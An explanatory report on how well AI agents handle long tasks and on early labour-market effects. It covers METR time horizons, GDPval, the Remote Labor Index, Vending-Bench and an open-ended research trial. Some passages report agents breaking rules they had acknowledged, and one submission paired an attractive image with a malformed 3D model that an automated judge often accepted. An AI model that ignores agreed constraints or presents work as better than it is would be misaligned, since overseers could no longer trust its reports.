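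Recovering from mistakes affects the result as much as accuracy does. Suppose a system makes an error on one step in 100 but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage. Without any improvement in its original accuracy or plan, the system can take 693 steps instead of 69 before its chance of avoiding lasting damage falls to about 50%.

### How METR measures time horizons

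Most jobs don't divide into equal steps, so METR measures tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR has skilled people complete a set of mostly software tasks and records their times. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

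success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for four hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

The table gives METR's estimates for several models. METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, so the figures come from two versions of the test.

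| Model | 50% horizon | Uncertainty interval | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 4 minutes | – | Expanded |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – | Original |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Expanded |
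| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | – | Expanded |

The growth is far too large to be due to chance, but the individual values are uncertain and depend considerably on the choice of tasks. According to METR (2026), the expanded test raised the horizon estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%, but lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

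Long tasks are also scarce, with only 31 of the expanded test's 228 tasks taking people eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses the very wide interval for Opus 4.6, which is partly due to this scarcity. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so the figure for that model is a lower limit.

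In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from press coverage and are less certain than the published estimates for earlier models.

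Doublings are also hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people two minutes were about as difficult for AI as tasks that took them 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

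### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the reaction to Mythos Preview on the grounds that a model that succeeds half the time may be of little use to an employer who cannot easily check its work. He points out that the 50% graph does not measure reliable performance, and that METR's tasks would still be difficult for the model if it had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time.

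A simple model predicts the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent might fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. The 80% horizon would be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, the same ratio as in the table of steps above.

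Measured ratios of 80% to 50% horizons are lower, and they have fallen. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. The table gives the ratio for three later models. GPT-5's figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which quotes METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
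|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, before the March correction | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes. If Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half. On METR's curve, its success rate is 80% on a 27-minute task, below the 94% expected from a constant failure rate, and 33% on a 16-hour task, above the expected 10%.

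Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on half of the tasks, and with every 20 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but across all the tasks its 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon only about 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Because the two kinds of task differ so much in difficulty, the agent fails at many short tasks but completes some very long ones.

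Others have read the low ratio as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord himself came to this view in 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support this reading, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk of failure stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. Zhao reports that in 83% of cases, an agent's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Much of the variation in the risk of failure must therefore come from differences between tasks.

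Zhao also used the repeated attempts to test whether the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For five leading models on the original test, the risk does not appear to fall, but this finding relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. On the expanded test, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even a clear result could have another explanation, because the time a task takes humans may be only a loose measure of its difficulty for AI. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals.

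For an employer, consistent failures on certain tasks are easier to handle than random ones, because a person can learn which tasks to keep.

### What a time horizon mixes together

METR's tasks differ in much more than how much planning they need. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* argued that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. That difficulty could come from planning, execution or memory. Kwa and colleagues also read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by another model, and saw a marked improvement in adapting to mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions. Some of the growth in horizons therefore probably came from better recovery from mistakes.

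Knowledge of the particular work also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for AI models, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. It also estimates that, by October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These company estimates suggest a far shorter 50% horizon than METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes such gaps to the messiness of real work.

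METR's own descriptions of its tasks support part of this criticism. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR on several differences from ordinary work: a program scores each task automatically, no other agents take part, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for relevant information unprompted. Planning may be hardest in those conditions, because the agent cannot easily tell whether its plan is working.

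The November update included tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Scoring arguments needs little planning in the usual sense, so these failures may reflect poor judgement about what is worthwhile more than poor planning.

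A time horizon also depends on the system around the model. Marcus suggests that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify results. Written reasoning also helps, because a model can use it to work out a plan and keep intermediate results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without written reasoning and put the 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the gap between this estimate and a horizon of a working week does not measure the value of written reasoning. The test also took away a place to store information as well as a place to plan.

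### Looking for a minimum level of planning

GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, solved none of the 360 planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues set, but people still found many uses for it. A model therefore does not need to pass difficult planning tests to become widely used, although this may not be true of systems that work without a person to do the planning.

The planning scores show no obvious threshold. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems and GPT-5 solved 205, but OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, including how it trained them to reason. Readers could not infer how much planning a job needs even from a sudden jump in the scores.

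A better experiment would give one agent plans of different quality for the same long tasks, hold its memory and tools fixed, and record how often it finished. If it finished far less often once plans fell below a certain quality, that would be direct evidence that those tasks require a minimum quality of plan. Existing experiments cover only parts of this. Sinha and colleagues gave every model a perfect plan, while PlanBench and its successors score a plan without testing whether the model could carry it out in a changing environment.

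## Trials on complete pieces of paid work

Paid work requires many skills at once, unlike planning puzzles and running totals, which each test one. Since 2025 several groups have tested whether AI systems can produce work that a client, manager or colleague would accept. The systems tend to score lower in trials where they must do more of the remembering and planning themselves. But those trials also require more visual skill, more judgement or the use of more unusual file formats, and in their records evaluators attribute failures to these demands at least as often as to memory or planning.

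### Tasks that come with all the information

At MIT FutureTech, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They had GPT-5 turn 6,648 tasks from the O\*NET database into 12,078 scenarios of about 150 words, each with all the facts needed for an answer. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote replies of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation rated the replies from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the reply without edits.

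Of more than 60,000 ratings, 60% were 7 or higher, and 27% were for replies judged better than an average employee's work. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models improved from about 60% to over 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the AI systems. A tenfold increase in the time a person needs lowered the success rate from 60% to about 53%, and Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant decline in half of the 22 job families. They calculated a much steeper decline for METR's software tasks, where the same increase would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%. Errors in the workers' time estimates could make the decline in their tasks look smaller than it is, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

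Mertens and colleagues suggest that success falls steeply when longer tasks contain more steps that depend on earlier ones. Their own scenarios contain few such steps for the AI. A model that answers a 150-word brief in one reply has almost nothing to remember, even if a person would spend a week on the same assignment. The flat curve is therefore good evidence that human working time alone doesn't make a task hard for AI. It is poor evidence that AI could do a week's work inside a firm, because the design leaves out shared files, office software and repeated conversations. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, calls getting AI from the task into the workplace the "last mile problem", according to Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*

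OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also supplies the context but requires finished files, such as spreadsheets, slides and reports. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. Other experts compared unlabelled human and AI work on 220 of these tasks, which had taken people nearly seven hours on average. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human version in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

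The OpenAI researchers sorted the experts' written reasons for preferring the human version into categories. The most common reason for Claude, Gemini and Grok was failure to follow the instructions fully, and for GPT-5 it was formatting errors. Responses from Gemini and Grok often mentioned a file that was not included. The categories did not include memory or planning, although a model might miss an instruction because it lost track of it. Other experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losses. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 3% of ratings were "catastrophic".

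GPT-5 made some of the formatting errors because it didn't check its work. When it was given a longer prompt with instructions to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate in comparisons rose by 5 percentage points.

GDPval also includes the only experiment in this group that deliberately left more of the planning to the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. However, the cuts removed several kinds of information at once, so the worse performance may partly reflect not knowing which format the client wanted, for example, rather than difficulty choosing the next step.

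The results also show how reliable an AI must be to save time when an expert has to check its work. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to review an AI's work and 404 minutes to do the task by hand. If the expert lets the AI try once and redoes any inadequate work from scratch, the AI saves time only if its success rate is above about 27%. In OpenAI's estimates, GPT-4o, with a 12.5% success rate, made experts slower, while GPT-5, at 39%, made them 1.12 times as fast. The 27% threshold applies to the quality of the whole product, and a model could reach it by improving at any of the skills involved.

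### Knowledge that nobody has written down

GDPval leaves out work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, but METR's randomised trial with software developers included a great deal of it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each one.

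The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

In this trial the developers supplied nearly all the long-term memory and planning. They remembered why the code looked as it did, chose the approach and checked the result. A developer using AI therefore had plenty of both skills available, but still worked more slowly than a developer alone. One plausible reason is that the AI cannot use what a developer knows until someone types it in, which takes time. METR found that the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and some participants complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project.

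That evidence is only suggestive, because METR randomised access to AI, not how much the AI knew about the code. METR also listed unreliable AI output and the size of the projects among the likely causes. Researchers could test the memory explanation by giving only some of the developers an AI with a good written history of the project.

METR repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both uncertainty intervals included a small slowdown. Many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made the gain look smaller than it was. Newer coding agents can search a project themselves, so they may have recovered some of the missing context, but they were also better at writing code.

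### Whole freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music, data analysis and simple games. Freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, with a median of 11.5. Each AI receives the client's brief and input files, and three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

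When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports pass rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates these results to July and reports 16.1% for Fable 5.

Mazeika and colleagues coded the faults in the original agents' work from roughly 400 evaluations. One piece of work could have several.

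| Fault | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

Evaluators classified faults in the finished work without examining how the agent produced it, so the same fault could have several causes. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. It might have forgotten the length, planned badly, or had a video tool that couldn't make anything longer. Even inconsistency, the fault that looks most like a memory problem, can come from a tool. A house changed its appearance from one 3D view to the next, for example, but a tool that generates every picture separately would produce the same result however well the agent remembered the first one.

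Mazeika and colleagues also offered a cognitive explanation, based on the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. They thought many failures came from an inability to check work and fix mistakes, especially in projects with complex visual or interactive parts. This is an informed interpretation, but they did not classify the projects by cognitive skill, so it is less well supported than the counts in the table.

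Later results suggest that project length is probably not why the models fail. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that take people longer. The models still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick work for a professional, but they finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes when a person would need hours.

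Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. The agents in the July update had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic that inspected each product and sent it back for revision. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better controlled because both ran in Claude Code with these additions, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. The published examples show more accurate floor plans, more detailed 3D models and smoother animation. These are improvements in visual work and the use of software, and none of them demonstrates better memory.

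AI systems are still weak at checking work. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. An evaluator who opens the model sees the problem at once. An automated judge, which the Center had calibrated on earlier agents, accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted. An AI critic can supply some of the judgement a worker agent lacks, but it misses similar kinds of flaws.

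### Running a simulated business

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work ends when it submits the files. An AI running a business must also keep track of money, stock and deliveries, and handle the consequences of its earlier decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model manages one simulated vending machine. It orders stock by email and instructs a second AI agent that does the physical work.

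Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run failed after about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine produced errors. Its reaction to those errors did the lasting damage. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and sent an email protesting fees charged after the closure.

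Limited memory does not seem to be the main cause of such breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when the context window filled up and when runs failed. This fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that an error left in the history makes further errors more likely, so remembering a false belief perfectly does not help an agent.

Agents newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet still have trouble with a harder version of the job. In *AutoVend* (October 2026), an agent runs a network of machines that share a warehouse. Stock earns nothing while it sits in the warehouse, and every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based inventory program.

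Such a program keeps an exact record of the stock and reorders by fixed rules, but it has no general ability to plan. If a few rules are enough to beat most of the agents, ordinary software could supply much of the memory and planning this job needs. A firm could leave reordering to the program and use the AI for emails to suppliers.

### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial in this section that left the most planning to the AI. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model that works on tables of data was built to handle. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use,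 rented processors and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging the processors and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People had to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

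The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones. The agents went wrong when small experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, committed to arguing that no good detector existed. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for faults that the human reviewers later found too, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

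The agents could make plans and revise small parts of them, but they failed to abandon a plan that was not working. The scaffold let them start again with a fresh subagent, but they rarely did. This is the clearest planning failure in any of the trials, and it could not have shown up in a test where every rule is known in advance.

The agents also broke rules they had acknowledged early on about page length, time for exploration and how often to seek outside reviews. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to the way the software compressed the history when the context window filled up. But memory loss probably wasn't the main reason for the rejections. A bug reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, erasing accumulated context each time, yet both runs failed in much the same way. The paper from the run with more resets did receive the lower score, and two runs are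 too few to establish how much memory loss contributed.

The labels for the failures are less certain than the timings, budgets and review scores, which are records. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failure modes, including poor judgement and a lack of creative problem solving, but some coauthors thought the agents had instead become locked into their early conclusions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and the core team disclosed that some of its members doubt that runaway AI self-improvement is near. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold produced most of the same failures but reversed one. Opus 4.8 had left more than half of its model-use budget unspent in both runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of it in just over two days.

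### Rival explanations for the lower scores

The table roughly orders the trials of AI working alone by how much memory and planning they leave to the AI. It includes APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law that Brand and Burnham also reviewed.

| Trial | Human time | What the AI must remember or plan | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Mostly 1 to 10 hours | Very little: one reply to a complete brief | Over 70% success on 1.5-hour tasks (2025) |
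| GDPval | 7 hours on average | How to produce the files | 74% wins or ties (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours on average | Which of many files matter | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours on average | All the steps of a project | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| *AutoVend* | – | Stock, trips and the effects of earlier decisions | Four of five agents below a rule-based program (October 2026) |
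| Kirgis and colleagues | Months | The research plan and when to change it | Both papers rejected (August 2026) |

The results get worse down the table, as expected from the claim by Morris and colleagues. But the rows do not form a single scale, because a tie with an expert, a client's acceptance and a conference review are different standards.

Task length doesn't explain well why scores are higher on some benchmarks than on others. In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks and only 30% on APEX-Agents' two-hour ones. Success fell as tasks got longer within GDPval, but not within the Remote Labor Index. APEX-Agents mixes useful files with irrelevant ones, which may account for some of its difficulty. Its creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the low score doesn't show how much the irrelevant files alone reduce performance.

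File formats and visual skill better explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Both supply all the necessary information, yet the top scores in the same month were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the index. GDPval mostly involves research and writing, while the index includes many projects in 3D modelling, video and design. The coded faults fit this explanation, as do the index's early successes, which were mainly in audio, images, writing and simple code. Brand and Burnham also point to the index's longer projects, but its results on project length count against that.

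In the research trial, the agents mainly struggled to judge whether the evidence was good enough and to change course when it wasn't. Visual skill cannot explain this difficulty, since the work consisted of code and text. More memory would not obviously have helped, because the agents had the negative reviews in front of them.

The newest models do better on some long pieces of work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests professional workflows with verifiable results in 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the benchmark's 122 public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. These scores are much higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, but because the tasks are different, the scores do not show that the gap on freelance projects has closed.

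GDPval is the test on which AI has come closest to matching experts, and it has matched them if winning or tying most comparisons is enough. It is hard to say which skill made the difference, because OpenAI has not published the same breakdown of why models lost for the later models. Greater general ability doesn't guarantee a higher score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of business workflows but scored about 45 Elo points lower on the company's own version of GDPval, which would mean winning about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45. Astra may have scored lower because it stopped working too early, as the research agents did when they left most of their budget unused.

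## What usage, company and employment data show

Trials of paid work test AI on tasks that researchers chose. Usage logs, company surveys and payroll records cover what happens once people have the systems at work, so they should test the claim by Morris and colleagues. The earliest effects on the demand for labour seem to have begun with chatbots that kept nothing from one session to the next. This counts against the idea that a model itself needs a lot of memory and planning before it affects work, although the people using those chatbots could remember and plan themselves.

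### How much people leave to AI agents

Anthropic's regular Economic Index matches conversations with its Claude models to tasks in the O\*NET database. The September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* suggests that a lack of context limits complex uses of AI in business. A model can't do sophisticated work for a firm without the relevant information, and some firms would have to make expensive changes to their data and organisation to supply it.

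This is the most direct usage evidence that missing information holds AI back, but it isn't quite evidence about memory. An assistant with perfect memory would still lack a client's history if it was in an inbox the assistant couldn't read. Anthropic also inferred the limit from patterns of use rather than by comparing firms that differed only in how much context they supplied.

Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, give some idea of how much planning people leave to it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measures "turns", the periods when the agent works without stopping. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. These figures aren't comparable with METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take people.

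The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic concludes that existing models could work with less supervision than people give them, which would mean that the limit was partly trust or habit, not only planning skill. Between August and December 2025, its own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupt it more often. They seem to switch from checking each step to watching for problems.

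None of these figures separates the agent's planning from the user's. A turn may last 45 seconds because the agent can't plan further, or because the user has already divided the work into small requests. Programmers still use the tool heavily despite the short turns. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### What companies report

The best-known argument that AI's poor memory holds companies back comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA research project at MIT. It found that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return from generative AI, and attributes this to tools that do not retain feedback, adapt to a firm's context or improve with use. One lawyer told the researchers that a chatbot was good for first drafts but repeated its mistakes because it did not learn from earlier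 edits.

The NANDA report's method is too weak to support that diagnosis. NANDA interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior staff and reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed projects. The sample was not random, six months is a short time to look for returns, and the explanation rests largely on what interviewees thought had gone wrong. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, which the report presents as part of the remedy.

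Forgetfulness can't be the whole reason why people used one kind of tool and abandoned another. They also found that employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal chatbot accounts for work, including at companies that had bought no official subscription. Interviewees said those chatbots were forgetful too.

The consultancy McKinsey runs a larger survey, which collected 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, compared with 39% in the previous year's survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

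Over that year AI products got longer contexts, better notes and stronger planning. If poor memory had been the main obstacle to profit, the share of companies reporting an effect on profit might have started to rise. However, a year is short, and the products may still have had less memory and planning ability than needed. The question also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company that reported a small effect in 2025 and tripled it in 2026 would leave the share unchanged.

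Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. This is weak evidence of a gain, because METR's developers believed the same while AI was slowing them down. McKinsey found that the share of respondents who had expected workforce declines in 2025 was about double the share who now reported them.

Companies also use agents to supply memory. In IDM's summary, 11% of respondents reported scaled-up agents in knowledge management, which includes finding and organising a firm's own documents. Only IT was higher, at 12%, and manufacturing was at 3%.

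### More code, but fewer extra releases

In programming, where the codebase already serves as a record of past work, He and colleagues (July 2026) reported that 802 developers were producing 2.09 times their baseline number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). This is a large increase in activity, but the number of pull requests is a poorer measure of value, since an agent can split the same work into more, smaller changes.

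Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Models of partial automation predict this pattern when only one part of the work speeds up. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes and deal with problems the tests find before the code is released. Better memory could help with review, because a reviewer needs to know why the code is written the way it is. It would do much less to increase downloads, which depend on whether people want the product.

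A 30% increase in releases would be a large effect in most industries. But it came from agents working with developers, who could supply whatever memory and planning the agents lacked, so it is weak evidence of the minimum an agent would need to replace a developer.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up their tasks, and compares the most exposed two fifths with the rest. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower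 than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall, so there is no sign of widespread displacement.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. In their regressions, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations lost about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. That control may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at much of what formal education teaches. It may instead remove a separate shock to educated work, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic.

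The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at 2 points between 2022 and 2024 compared with 13 in the payroll data. The survey estimate cannot be distinguished from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services. The decline in the payroll data is steepest in states where people use Claude most, as one would expect if AI contributed to it.

Critics have offered other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, but controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to them barely changes the estimate.

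Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. The timing also fits, since Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began to fall behind other hiring in early 2022, when ChatGPT was still months away.

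Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched this specification as closely as their payroll data allowed and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, tested the remote-work explanation in the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate. The decline in young workers was almost as large after controlling for the change in each occupation's remote work, but it shrank by up to half after also controlling for the level. Remote work may explain a good part of the decline, but probably not all of it.

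Dominski and colleagues also cite Fairlie and Wu, who found no rise in unemployment among recent college graduates through the summer of 2026. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Dominski and colleagues found the decline concentrated among young people without a degree, especially in office and customer service work. Unemployment statistics also don't count someone who was never hired as a receptionist as an unemployed receptionist. Null results from the Nordic countries are harder to reconcile with a strong effect of AI, because workers there could use the same chatbots.

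### What the tools could do when the effects began

If an AI system needs persistent memory to reduce demand for labour, AI should not have reduced that demand before products had persistent memory. ChatGPT kept nothing between chats until OpenAI began testing a memory feature in February 2024.

It is easier to tell which AI abilities caused an early effect than a late one. Firms take time to change, so a fall in hiring in 2026 could be a delayed response to the chatbots of 2023. A fall in 2023 cannot be a response to the abilities of later agents unless firms anticipated them, as a firm might if it stopped training juniors because it expected AI to do their work by 2026.

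Freelance markets largely avoid that problem, since a client who needs an article this week gains nothing by waiting for a better model. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) studied job posts on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that was easy to automate had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that relied on manual skills. The remaining posts were more complex and paid more. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found smaller declines among freelancers in affected occupations, of about 2% in monthly jobs and 5% in monthly earnings, and a strong record with past clients did not protect freelancers from these declines.

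The table lists these dates alongside the tools' abilities. The stages come from Dominski and colleagues, and each begins when a kind of tool came into wide use at work. The planning scores are from the 360 problems that Corrêa and colleagues set. The employment figures for 2025 and 2026 are how much employment fell over three years for each standard deviation increase in exposure, which is roughly the difference in exposure between the average office job and the average computer job.

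| Stage | Memory between sessions | Planning problems solved | What had happened to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (from March 2023) | None at first, then short saved facts from 2024 | GPT-3.5: 0 | Fewer freelance posts; young workers in exposed jobs start to fall behind |
| Reasoning models (from January 2025) | Saved facts and access to past chats | DeepSeek-R1: 157 | 3% to 5% fewer workers under 30 |
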